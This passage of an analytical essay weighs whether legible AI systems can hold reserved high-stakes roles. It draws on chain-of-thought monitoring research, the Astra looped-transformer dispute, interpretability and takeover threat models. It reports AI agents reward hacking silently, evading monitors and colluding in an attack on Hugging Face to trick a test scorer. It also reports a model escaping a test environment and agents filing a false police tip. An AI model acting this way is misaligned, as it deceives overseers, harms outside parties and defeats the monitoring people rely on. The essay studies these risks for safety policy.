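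An operator who reserves a job for models with readable reasoning could end up with a model whose reasoning only its developer can read. OpenAI, for example, hid the chain of thought of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users. According to Pachocki, it did this mainly to protect the text from pressure to look good, and partly to stop competitors from training their own models on it.

### Following the stronger system's advice

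People can also leave the legible system in place but stop relying on it. Suppose a legible system makes the official decision to approve or reject each of 1,000 requests and is right 90% of the time. Its operator also consults an unconstrained system that is right 99% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the two systems disagree on 108 requests, and the unconstrained one is right on 99 of them.

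An operator who notices this will soon side with the stronger system every time. That is sensible if all mistakes are equally bad, since it raises accuracy from 90% to 99%. But the nine cases may include the rare, disastrous ones that led someone to reserve the role. The operator could look for them by reading the legible system's reasons whenever the two disagree, which is feasible for 108 disagreements but probably not for 108,000.

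This kind of takeover is hard to detect because nobody has broken a rule. The records show that the approved system ran and that a person signed the decision. An inspector would have to compare the decisions with the advice of a system that officially has no part in them.

### The case of OpenAI's Astra

A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how hard it is to protect readable reasoning, even when everyone involved says they value it. On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released the model, the news site The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer.

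An ordinary transformer passes each fragment of text once through a stack of layers. The number of layers limits how many steps of work the model can do in a row before it has to write something down. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that the model can carry a result from a later layer back to an earlier one only by writing it as text. It therefore has to use its chain of thought as working memory for hard enough tasks.

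A looped transformer feeds the output of a block of layers straight back into the same block, without writing anything. If a model has *a* opening layers, a block of *b* layers that runs *r* times, and *c* closing layers, then

depth = a + r × b + c

A model with 10 opening layers, a block of 20 and 10 closing layers has a depth of 40 if the block runs once. If the block runs three times, the depth is 80, but the model still stores only 40 layers of weights.

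Looped models can save a lot of money. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) cites studies in which they matched standard models with 50% to 90% less computing power, at a time when many business customers were complaining about their AI bills. Reasoning that never appears as text is also harder for competitors to copy, which can make illegibility itself commercially valuable to an AI company.

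Safety researchers reacted with alarm. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Hashim (2026) reported in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning that a model does in internal numbers instead of words. Kokotajlo, who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, swore in response and later argued that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

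Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Suppose, using invented numbers, that GPT-4 had 100 layers. Astra could then do at most 200 steps in a row before writing a fragment, and up to a million in a row by writing a chain of thought 5,000 fragments long. A model with that limit would still have to put most of a long argument into text. Hashim notes that Pachocki didn't deny using recurrence, and reads the reply as a claim that OpenAI was using it cautiously.

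Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, also thought the technique was less unusual than it sounded. Reusing layers adds hidden computation before each fragment, but so does adding ordinary layers, and companies had been making models bigger for years without a comparable outcry.

However, loops are easier to add than layers. A developer who wants a deeper ordinary model has to train a larger network, but may be able to run a looped model more times after training. Huginn, a small research model, was trained with up to 32 loops and could then run with 64. It isn't clear that extra loops would be worthwhile in a large model. Ouro, a later looped model, used four loops, and the much larger Loopie used two. Developers could still end up competing to build models that loop hundreds of times, but published research doesn't yet show a trend in that direction.

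Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Pachocki all co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, as Constantin pointed out during the dispute. The 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity, listed new architectures among the threats to it, and asked developers to weigh monitorability in their decisions. But it did not specify how much monitorability is enough. Pachocki could therefore consider a limited loss of monitorability compatible with the paper, while his critics saw the start of the decline it had warned about.

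OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, based largely on tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI also judged Astra better aligned than Sol. Tomek Korbak, by then at OpenAI, attributed the drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence and ruled out both the architecture and direct training on the chain of thought as causes. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a 2026 forum post, accepts that capability explains much of the decline but argues that the drop departs too far from the earlier trend for capability to explain all of it.

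With Astra, a shared belief in the value of legibility, without an agreed minimum, didn't prevent legibility from declining in a single generation. The case is not an example of displacement, because nobody had reserved a role for a legible system that Astra then took over. Astra is a general model that OpenAI built for a market in which readable reasoning is one consideration among many.

That could still reduce the supply of legible systems for reserved roles. The most practical ones today are general models with readable chains of thought, and a power company can't buy one if developers stop making them. If Korbak is right about the cause, banning looped transformers wouldn't solve this, because any sufficiently capable model would have the same problem. The power company would have to keep using weaker models.

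### Legibility that wears away in training

A developer can also lose legibility without choosing a new design. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's chain of thought. Google looked for reward hacking, or getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, while words about hacking in its chain of thought fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the chain of thought did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

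Suppose the model hacked 1,000 times at the start and that the 26% rise in signs reflects a 26% rise in hacks.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks in total | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Silent hacks | 112 | 459 |

Cheating rose by 26% and silent cheating roughly quadrupled, but an overseer who counted only the hacks mentioned in the text would think that cheating had fallen by about 10%.

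Mentions of hacking stayed about constant in a comparable run after Google removed the visibility of the thoughts. This suggests that the pressure on the thoughts caused the decline, and that developers can avoid this particular problem. But this was one small experiment, and other kinds of pressure are harder to remove.

Korbak and colleagues describe several ways training could make a model's reasoning a less reliable guide to its behavior. If training rewards a model for final answers that look good, its reasoning may start to look good too, because the same weights produce both. A developer who uses chains of thought to find and fix flaws in training tasks may also select, over many rounds, for cheating that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning. For example, if models mention nine exploits but not a tenth, the developer fixes the nine and keeps training with the tenth in place.

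Pachocki adds that reasoning and output are becoming harder to separate. Models now mix private reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. He expects monitoring to become harder for this reason, and because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing anything.

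The decline can go unnoticed for some time. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, could control its chain of thought better than any current model, but that nobody knew because the relevant benchmark didn't exist when Google released the model. An operator who approved a legible system once and then accepted routine updates could end up with an illegible one without noticing.

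Several legible systems can also become illegible together. The dangers that Reid and colleagues examine include agents whose messages to each other gradually become unreadable to humans, and agents that coordinate through signals hidden in ordinary text. An overseer might follow every agent's reasoning and still not know what the agents have agreed. Reid and colleagues present these as failures to guard against and don't estimate how often they happen. They also point out that a company can't control the whole system once its agents deal with those of other organisations. A power company could require its own agents to use plain English, but it would have to persuade its suppliers to do the same.

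### Interpreting a strong system after training

The most serious rival to a legible design may be an unconstrained system that people learn to interpret afterwards. The developer trains the system for performance alone and handles interpretation separately. ARC preferred this arrangement because the extra work goes into the reporter, which does the interpreting, and the predictor is left unchanged. If the interpretation were good enough, legible designs would lose their roles, but there would be no reason to regret it because buyers would get both the stronger system and the assurance.

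The tools are getting better. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, for example, use two retrained copies of the model under study. One describes an internal state h in words, and the other tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. If the rebuilt state is ĥ, the aim is roughly to minimise

error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

A description that leaves out most of the state will give a large error, so the words have to carry information. But the two copies could reduce the error by giving words private meanings that mislead human readers. A description can also be mostly accurate but wrong about the one detail an overseer cares about.

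Some evidence suggests that interpretability can find misconduct in frontier models. In April 2026, Transformer, the site that published Hashim's article, drew on interpretability work to report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could tell when it was breaking rules and tried to hide it. Catching some cases is useful, but it doesn't show how many others the tools missed.

Looped models may be easier to interpret than the alarm over Astra suggested. *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a 30-hour student project, applied the logit lens to Huginn. This method converts the model's internal state partway through its work into the word it would write if it stopped there. Sometimes the sequence of words showed Huginn gradually correcting a wrong answer. In an informal test on Ouro, over 95% of the words stayed the same from one loop to the next, so a monitor could concentrate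 on the few that changed. However, many of the changes only affected phrasing, and a changed word doesn't show why it changed. A chain of thought is much more informative because it gives an overseer connected sentences rather than one word per loop.

None of this is yet a dependable replacement. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues thought that reliable interpretability tools for overseeing AI agents would require further breakthroughs. A year later, Pachocki wrote that researchers can find small mechanisms inside a network but cannot describe its overall behaviour in terms people can fully understand. He hopes to train monitors with direct access to a network's internals. *Astra is hard to monitor* is more pessimistic and argues that OpenAI has no promising backup if chain-of-thought monitoring fails. OpenAI needs one more than almost anyone, so the lack of one is fairly strong evidence that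 the tools were not ready in September 2026.

Interpretability tools might not need to be very good, though. If a legible system fails once in 20,000 tasks and an unconstrained one makes an error once in 2,500, the unconstrained system is equally safe when overseers and their tools catch 87.5% of its errors (1/2,500 × 12.5% = 1/20,000). If a later version makes an error only once in 10,000 tasks, they need to catch only half. As models make fewer ordinary mistakes, even a mediocre interpretability tool could make the legible system a poor choice.

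That calculation assumes the tool catches a representative sample of the errors. It fails if the worst errors are the hardest to see, as they would be with a model that hides its aims. Developers could cause this problem themselves by retraining a model every time a tool reports something bad. This may select for faults the tool can't detect, as pressure on visible thoughts seems to have produced silent cheating in Google's experiment.

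Interpretation after training therefore seems closer to replacing readable chains of thought than to replacing designs whose mechanisms engineers understand. Chains of thought and activation monitors both provide warnings, and an overseer can use whichever provides more. But a grid operator can't use a monitor that catches most errors to establish that a controller will never open the wrong breaker. The operator would also have to repeat the interpretation whenever the developer replaced the model, while engineers can rely on the same analysis of a simple controller for as long as it stays in service.

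### Why legible systems might keep some roles

Some buyers will pay for assurance even when a stronger system is available. OpenAI's conduct is evidence of this. Kahn reports that OpenAI says it limited looping in Astra to keep the reasoning legible. OpenAI also says it monitors all of Astra's tool-using work for outside customers, at "significant compute cost". It did both in the general market, where the pressure not to is probably greatest. A power company or hospital that fears one catastrophic failure should be willing to pay more. But OpenAI set its own limit and can relax it, and a buyer who pays for assurance this year may stop after ten years without an accident.

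A legible system can also narrow the gap by giving parts of its job to stronger systems and checking the results. Suppose it takes ten hours to do a job that an unconstrained system finishes in one. It delegates a share d of the job and spends 15 minutes checking each hour of the unconstrained system's work. The total time in hours is

10 × (1 − d) + 1.25 × d

If the legible system can delegate 80% of the job, the total time falls from ten hours to three. At 95%, it falls to about 1.7 hours. The legible system is still slower, but many operators could accept the difference.

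Delegation works only for parts of a task that someone can check easily. Reid and colleagues observe that agents do well in software engineering because programs can test the output and errors show up quickly. They do worse in law, where a qualified person has to judge the work, and in long-term planning, where nobody can say whether a plan was the best one. A legible system would have to do more of the legal and planning work itself. Parts that pass their own tests can also fail in combination. For example, each of several changes to a grid's settings might be safe alone, but together they could leave two cities dependent on one line. The legible system has to understand how the parts fit together, or it becomes another official decision-maker that only passes on a stronger system's choices.

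Roles with a fixed standard, such as railway signalling, are the easiest for legible AI to keep, because the legible system never has to match the strongest one. The railway can also stop retraining the system once it works, so further training can't make it less legible. But the railway still needs compatible hardware and engineers who know the design, and both become scarce if everyone else switches to other systems, as Ada's users found.

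## Does holding these roles help if unconstrained systems run everything else?

Suppose legible systems keep running the electric grid and railway signals and checking the work of stronger AI. Unconstrained systems write the software, manage the companies, advise the governments and do most of the science. People are then safer from a faulty grid controller, but they may be no safer from the unconstrained systems.

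### Dangerous systems in ordinary jobs

The strategy sorts jobs by how much damage a hidden fault could do in them, but a capable system can also do damage that has little to do with its job. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, and they joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

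Hardly anyone would reserve the job of taking a practice test for legible AI, because a wrong answer only lowers the agent's score. But in this case, the harm fell on a company that wasn't running the test.

OpenAI had asked these agents to hack something, so a break-in was closer to their assigned task than it would be to a bookkeeping system's. But the same general model often does both jobs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because both take the same skill. Likewise, a model that can find flaws in its owner's software can find them in a bank's. METR did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, so this incident doesn't show how far they would have gone.

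A supporter of reserved roles could treat every job as high-stakes if the system doing it could hack a bank, but the list of reserved roles would then include most of what frontier models do. Requiring legible systems for all of it would raise the cost of nearly all AI work, which the short list was meant to avoid.

### Keeping up across the board

Unconstrained systems could also gain power without attacking anyone, by being better at earning money, doing research and making deals. This is harmless if they do what people want, as many of them may. The worry is about unaligned systems, which pursue goals nobody intended and which people may be unable to tell apart from the rest.

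In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano set out what people would need to keep their share of influence. The assumption is that whatever strategy an unaligned AI uses to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources can use a matching strategy and gain about as much influence. Their influence has to be flexible, meaning useful for many different goals, because people don't yet know what they will want. The name comes from game theory. In some symmetrical games, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

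Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. The people could divide into 99 groups with 1% each. If every group copied the AI's strategy equally well, people would keep 99% of the influence. They would need aligned systems that could carry out the same strategies, but they wouldn't have to be cleverer than the unaligned AI.

The argument needs aligned AI to be competitive in every field, because any ability can help an AI gain influence. An unaligned AI that falls behind in one field can concentrate on another. If people's trusted systems run power stations very well but design products poorly, the unaligned AI can get rich by selling products.

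Even a modest disadvantage compounds. Suppose people who insist on legible AI increase their wealth by 5% a year, while everyone else manages 10%. After 50 years, a dollar in the second group has grown to ten times as much as a dollar in the first. If the first group started with 90% of the world's wealth, it would have about 47% by then.

Reserving roles such as guarding banks and power stations for legible systems might stop an unaligned AI from taking what people own. But it wouldn't stop that AI from growing faster than its neighbours or claiming resources that nobody owns yet.

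Requiring an AI to be legible could make it harder for it to copy its rivals' strategies. Wei Dai, a commenter on Christiano's post, pointed out that people may be unable to understand, and therefore copy, a complex or subtle strategy. Dai distinguished between understanding the reasons for an action and having a procedure, perhaps with AI help, that scores how good the action is. An AI limited to plans that people understand could not use the subtlest strategies, even if its rivals did.

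Christiano replied that the AI he had in mind would learn from an even smarter AI, whose judgement of which resources are useful would reflect everything the unaligned systems knew. Dai took this to mean that people would evaluate the AI's plans without necessarily understanding them. If so, the reply defends aligned AI in general but not AI that has to stay within human concepts.

Christiano also worried about failures that have nothing to do with how good aligned AI is. Some people care less about the long-run future than an unaligned AI would, so they will put less effort into influencing it. He thought this might give the AI a one-time advantage, and Dai answered that people could still lose much of the future's potential value that way. Christiano was more concerned that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Reserving a few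 roles for legible AI would solve neither problem. For example, a pension fund could buy its electricity from a company with a legible grid controller and still let an unconstrained system manage all the fund's money.

### When ordinary use shifts power

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make an argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* that doesn't depend on any AI being unaligned. They observe that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well today, and argue that this is largely because these systems can't work without people. Wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending is about 70%. An ordinary person can buy a cup of coffee because thousands of others earn a living by growing, shipping and brewing it, and because the buyer earns money too.

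If AI does the work more cheaply, that dependence disappears. In a country that taxes all income at the same rate, a general strike by workers who earn 60% of income threatens at least 60% of government revenue. If their share falls to 5%, the direct loss is 5%, and the government has much less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect the changes to reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people.

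They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps living on investments or a government income, while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI systems can use these resources more profitably.

Reserved roles do little to interrupt this process. It happens through hiring, investment, entertainment and thousands of other activities in which no single decision is dangerous enough to reserve for legible AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose ground to those that give AI more control. Making every AI legible might not be enough either. If a perfectly obedient system recommended dismissing the staff because that is cheaper, the owner could read its reasoning and still dismiss them.

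In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it. In these accounts society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas in history people have organised, resisted and changed course. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door, but people decide whether to go through it.

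This is a fair criticism of the claim that disempowerment is the default, and Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance mainly to explain why it might fail. But people resist with strikes, votes, boycotts and taxes, and disempowerment would weaken those same powers. Opposition seems much more likely to succeed early, when employers and governments still need the people who object.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way of getting it back. Depending on AI need not lead to either. This suggests that people could reserve the jobs that would let them reverse course, such as counting votes, keeping property records and controlling the power supply to data centres, largely regardless of how much damage a fault in those jobs would do.

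They would also have to be able to withstand the economic loss from using that control. If unconstrained systems produce 20% of a country's income, its government could switch them off in an emergency and survive the recession. If they produce 95%, hardly any government would dare to switch them off, even though the switch might still work perfectly.

### Guarding the points that harm must pass

The strongest argument for reserving roles is that an attacker may have to get past a legible system in one of them. An AI trying to cause serious physical harm needs materials, electricity, money or human help. If legible systems approve large payments, screen orders for dangerous materials and control access to power stations, they may be able to stop an attack without anyone having to understand the AI behind it.

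Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, supports part of this case in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), where he considers detection more important than prevention. He quotes a former colleague's remark that an alarm protects a house better than a lock. A user who wants dangerous information from a chatbot has to get past its refusals only once, but has to avoid suspicion on every request to escape detection.

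A weak monitor can still be useful if a harmful project takes many requests. Suppose it detects 2% of harmful requests and a project needs 200 of them. If the chances are independent, the whole project goes undetected less than 2% of the time, since 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018. The chances won't be independent if the attacker has found a kind of request that the monitor never detects, because the attacker can then make all 200 requests of that kind.

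Guarding such points takes far fewer resources than competing across the whole economy, because the legible systems have to match their opponents only at those points. The resources needed grow with the number of points. Suppose defenders can hold a point with a tenth of the computing power that attackers bring against it. Because attackers can concentrate all their computing power on any one point, defenders need a tenth of the attackers' total at each, or twice the attackers' total for twenty points. Defenders can reduce this by moving computing power between points, but only if they notice the attack in time.

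The gates also have to cover every route. If legible AIs perfectly guard nine of ten ways to do the same harm, an attacker will use the tenth. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that a sufficiently powerful AI with almost any channel to the outside world would find a way to become independent of human infrastructure. If he's right, people couldn't list every route, since some would depend on science they don't know. For weaker attackers, such as today's agents or criminals who use them, a list of known routes might cover most of the danger.

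### Can the defenders stay ahead?

Barak also argues more broadly that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, because the damage such an agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. For example, today's North Korea, with an estimated 50 or more nuclear weapons, might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but it is poor and isolated because other countries are far stronger.

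Barak measures intelligence roughly in units of computing power and divides the world's supply into three parts. Attackers use some of it to do harm, defenders use some to keep people safe, and the rest goes to ordinary business. He expects the world to stay about as stable as it is now if defenders have sufficiently more computing power than attackers. He accepts that AI may help attackers more than defenders, but not infinitely more, and thinks very large attacks are disproportionately difficult. If aligned systems dominate, he also expects them to discover dangerous technologies first, which would give people time to prepare.

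The legibility cost makes this condition harder to meet if the defenders have to be legible. Let a be the attackers' share of all computing power, k the advantage that defenders need, and c the factor by which legibility multiplies the computing power for a given job. The defenders then need a share of

a × k × c

In the table, defenders need five times the attackers' effective strength (k = 5).

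| Attackers' share | No legibility cost | Tenfold cost | Hundredfold cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% | 50% |
| 1% | 5% | 50% | Impossible |
| 10% | 50% | Impossible | Impossible |

A few reserved roles could plausibly use 5% of the world's computing power, so legible defenders might cope with a few attackers, but they have no chance against a large share of the world's AI. The formula also favors the defenders, because it assumes that more computing power can always make up for a legible system's disadvantage.

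The attackers' share of computing power can change suddenly. The agents in the OpenAI test were using computing power for ordinary business until they attacked Hugging Face. One commenter on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* argued that AI systems are much more alike than people are, since the most powerful one can copy itself, and that if developers fail to align them, different systems will probably go wrong for the same reason. Another replied that systems from different companies will have quite different values. If the first commenter is right, a flaw in one popular model could move a large part of the world's computing power from the third group to the first, leaving defenders who had prepared for attackers with 0.1% of it to face attackers with 10%.

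The most detailed objection came from a commenter who expected superintelligent systems to produce about a century of technological progress in five years. This would include many new lethal technologies, and the defenders would have to cope with all of them. If there were ten, and each defence had a 95% chance of success, people would survive all ten about 60% of the time. At 99%, they would survive about 90% of the time. Some defences might also be out of reach even if they were possible in principle. Deflecting an asteroid is physically possible, for example, but nobody could have done it in 1825.

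Barak answered that he wasn't promising a good outcome. He meant that people should be able to contain unaligned systems that they completely dominate, as the United States dominates North Korea but not Russia.

This argument supports reserved roles only indirectly, because Barak's defenders don't have to be legible in every sense. He wants AI to make legible decisions that comply with written specifications, but he thinks understanding a network's inner workings is neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment. If reliable unconstrained systems could join the defence, the condition would be much easier to meet. A few legible systems might then be most useful for checking which of the others people can trust.

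### Ending the danger or shortening it

Guards and defenders have to keep succeeding for as long as anyone can build an unaligned system. Yudkowsky therefore thinks someone has to carry out a "pivotal act", an action large enough to prevent everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. *AGI Ruin* illustrates the scale required with the example of burning all GPUs, the chips that run AI, though Yudkowsky says this is not a real proposal.

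Yudkowsky claims that no weak system can perform such an act, so an AI that is safe only because it is weak can't either. If the act were easy, people could do it now without AI. He also argues that a developer who limits its own AI to safe uses doesn't limit anyone else's, so a rival destroys the world a few months later.

If Yudkowsky is right, a weaker system can do its own job well for years without affecting the outcome. This might not apply to a legible system if legibility made it more expensive but no less capable than its rivals. But people who plan for legible AI to lose the general market usually expect it to be weaker too.

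Christiano rejected the idea of a pivotal act in a reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that people would have very little chance of keeping control if extremely powerful unaligned systems were already running. But he thought aligned AI could shorten the dangerous period in several ways, none of which had to be decisive. It could advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. Free energy means easy opportunities, such as insecure computers nobody has fixed or profitable businesses nobody has started. He also expected AI to become useful for alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous.

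Legible systems in a few roles could help with the first two. A lab could reserve part of its research for them, or use them to study and document the misconduct of stronger systems. Legible systems would do much less to use up free energy, because that requires taking opportunities throughout the economy. Unconstrained systems would take most of those opportunities, which is reassuring only if most of those systems are aligned.

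Research needs a far smaller share of the world's resources than defence does, because others can copy its results. If a legible system that uses 1% of the world's computing power finds a way to align AI that takes few extra resources, the developers who control the other 99% can all use it. So an alignment MVP could pass Hubinger's test of reducing existential risk even if legible systems did little else.

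Work done in these roles has to produce results before unconstrained systems become dangerous. Yudkowsky guesses that within two years of the first developer being able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, Barak doubts that there will be a clear interval between the first expert-level AI researcher and the wide use of powerful agents. He expects AI's abilities to improve unevenly and companies to adopt it at different speeds, so AI will already be doing work in which it could cause great harm by the time a superhuman safety researcher exists. He would rather always spend a fixed, sufficiently high share of computing power on safety than wait for a period in which AI works on safety first.

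Other developers also have to use what the legible system discovers. Researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, and Barak notes that many systems still used MD5 as late as 2020. Governments could speed up adoption. Barak saw in the COVID-19 pandemic that they could mobilise quickly and enforce harsh measures, but Christiano wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that the pandemic had lowered his confidence that humanity would rise to such a challenge.

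A discovery that makes AI safer and adds 1% to training costs could spread without much help from governments. If it multiplies those costs by ten, developers who rejected legible AI as too expensive will probably reject the discovery for the same reason.

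## What rules could keep the roles reserved?

Power companies and hospitals have a reason to stop using a legible system if they can save money with an unconstrained one. In the simple cost model, an operator who bears only a tenth of the harm saves $4 per task by switching, even though society as a whole loses $41. A rule can keep the role reserved by removing the $4 saving, forbidding the switch, or slowing the progress that makes switching attractive.

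### Legal requirements

A law could allow only legible systems in named roles. An operator that does a million tasks a year would save $4 million by breaking the law. If inspectors have a one-in-ten chance of catching it, the fine has to exceed $40 million to make obeying cheaper. Many operators couldn't pay that much, so the regulator would probably also need the power to shut them down.

It also helps if someone already sells a product that meets the law. Riggs Smith points out that the interpretability tools in today's radiology products are saliency maps, which explain a result only after the model has produced it. A regulator who demanded real understanding now would have to ban those products. But if one company sold an imaging model that engineers understood thoroughly and that still worked at a new hospital, the regulator could tell other companies to match it. Riggs Smith gives two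 precedents.

In 1987 the American College of Radiology began a voluntary accreditation programme for clinics that X-ray breasts to look for cancer. According to Riggs Smith, only half the clinics applied, and half of those failed. Congress made accreditation compulsory in October 1992 through the Mammography Quality Standards Act, and could build on a working system because the College had already spent years testing clinics. From October 1994, clinics outside the veterans' health system needed a federal certificate to operate, which required accreditation.

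In the second case, seven people in the Chicago area died in the autumn of 1982 after someone put cyanide in capsules of the painkiller Tylenol. The Food and Drug Administration published rules for tamper-resistant packaging on 5 November, less than six weeks after the first deaths. It could act quickly because manufacturers already knew how to make seals and shrink bands. In 1986, though, a woman in New York State died after taking a poisoned capsule from a bottle with the new seals, and the agency later tightened the rules for capsules.

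These precedents suggest that people who want a legal requirement should have a legible product ready before a disaster, because legislators in a hurry will require whatever exists. However, a legible AI may be slower, more expensive and less accurate than the product it replaces, whereas a seal costs little and doesn't make a painkiller weaker, and mammography clinics are supposed to provide clear images anyway. Nobody has a test for legibility as simple as the tests for those earlier requirements. Inspectors can see whether a bottle has a seal, and mammography clinics X-ray a plastic block with fibres and specks of known sizes and count how many are visible.

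### Government purchasing

A government can also favour legible systems when it buys AI. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that federal agencies prefer interpretable AI for high-stakes uses and count a poor understanding of how a system works as part of its cost. For example, if a black box costs $10 million and a legible system costs $14 million, an agency that adds $5 million to the black box's cost for its opacity will choose the legible one.

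The memo also suggests advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product before anyone has made it. This could lower the price for other buyers too. In the earlier example, spreading the $1 billion cost of training a model over ten million tasks added $100 to the cost of each. If government agencies brought another 90 million tasks, training would add only $10 per task.

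But officials would have to guess how much to charge for opacity, and one who preferred the black box could make it win by setting the charge at $3 million instead of $5 million. The memo says that ranking systems by interpretability is currently difficult and suggests that the government's standards institute develop measures first. Purchasing rules also don't bind private companies, which run much of the electric grid. Agencies don't always buy what their own standards favour either, as the Ada and VAX cases showed.

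### Liability

If operators had to pay for all the harm they cause, many would choose the legible system without any other rule. But an opaque system can reduce what an operator pays, because victims have to show what went wrong and opacity makes that harder.

The Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* describes a dispute over nH Predict, a system used by the American insurer UnitedHealth. Patients lost coverage for nursing and rehabilitation that their doctors considered necessary. A Senate investigation found that the company's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it started using the system. UnitedHealth fought for years to limit what it had to disclose about how the system worked. In March 2026, a federal court ordered it to produce its policies, training materials, employee performance records and information about how its AI review board worked.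 Those documents may show how the company used the system, but they won't necessarily explain why the system made a particular prediction.

This can make legibility a disadvantage for the operator. In the original cost example, the unconstrained system costs $1 per task and causes $100 of expected harm, while the legible one costs $10 and causes $50. Suppose victims can prove every failure of the legible system but only half the failures of the unconstrained one. Including damages, the operator then pays $60 per task for the legible system and $51 for the unconstrained one. The unconstrained system is cheaper for the operator whenever victims can prove fewer than 59% of its failures.

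Legislators can counter this by changing who has to prove what. The European Union's new product liability rules cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026. They let a court presume that a product was defective if a defect is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The rules apply to manufacturers rather than operators, but a manufacturer that expects to pay more damages for opaque systems will probably charge more for them.

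It is also hard to hold anyone responsible when an AI agent does something nobody asked for. In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) argue that AI that can't be monitored undermines accountability, and that developers shouldn't make AI more capable in ways that make it harder to scrutinize. They start from the incidents of 2026. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems, Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies.

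When an AI agent breaks the law, investigators need to know whether it misunderstood its instructions, took a shortcut or pursued an aim of its own, since each explanation points to a different fault and perhaps a different culprit. The agent's chain of thought may be the only record that shows which explanation is correct. But this is a reason to want readable reasoning in any agent that could break the law, which would cover far more than a few reserved roles.

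A readable record is also useless if nobody keeps it. American state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence they must preserve (LaRoche, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, 2026). Even with perfect evidence, liability is inadequate for the worst disasters, because the damage would exceed what the operator could pay.

### Developers' own commitments

Operators can't choose legible systems if developers stop making them. To address this, Korbak and colleagues asked developers in a 2025 position paper to create standard tests of how monitorable a model's chain of thought is, publish the results in the document that accompanies each model, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release the model.

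The paper gives examples of such decisions. A developer might reconsider using a new architecture that lacks a readable chain of thought, and explain the choice if it releases the model anyway. If monitorability declines during training, the developer might go back to an earlier version. But it might accept a small decline if supervising the model's reasoning made the model much better aligned, so Korbak and colleagues warn against promising unconditionally to preserve today's chains of thought. They also make no recommendation on showing the reasoning to users, because embarrassing passages could lead developers to train the model to write reasoning that merely looks safe.

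This is sensible advice for a developer, but it doesn't give operators much certainty. A power company that plans to use a system for 20 years can't rely on a decision that its supplier reconsiders with every new model.

According to Constantin, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI formalizes the reporting requested in the paper as a filing to the AI Office, which supervises these models. Signing the code is voluntary, though it is one way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act's binding duties. The code gives transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of a safeguard but sets no minimum that a model must meet. Officials may therefore learn that a model has become harder to read, but the filing alone doesn't stop anyone from selling the model or using it to run a power station.

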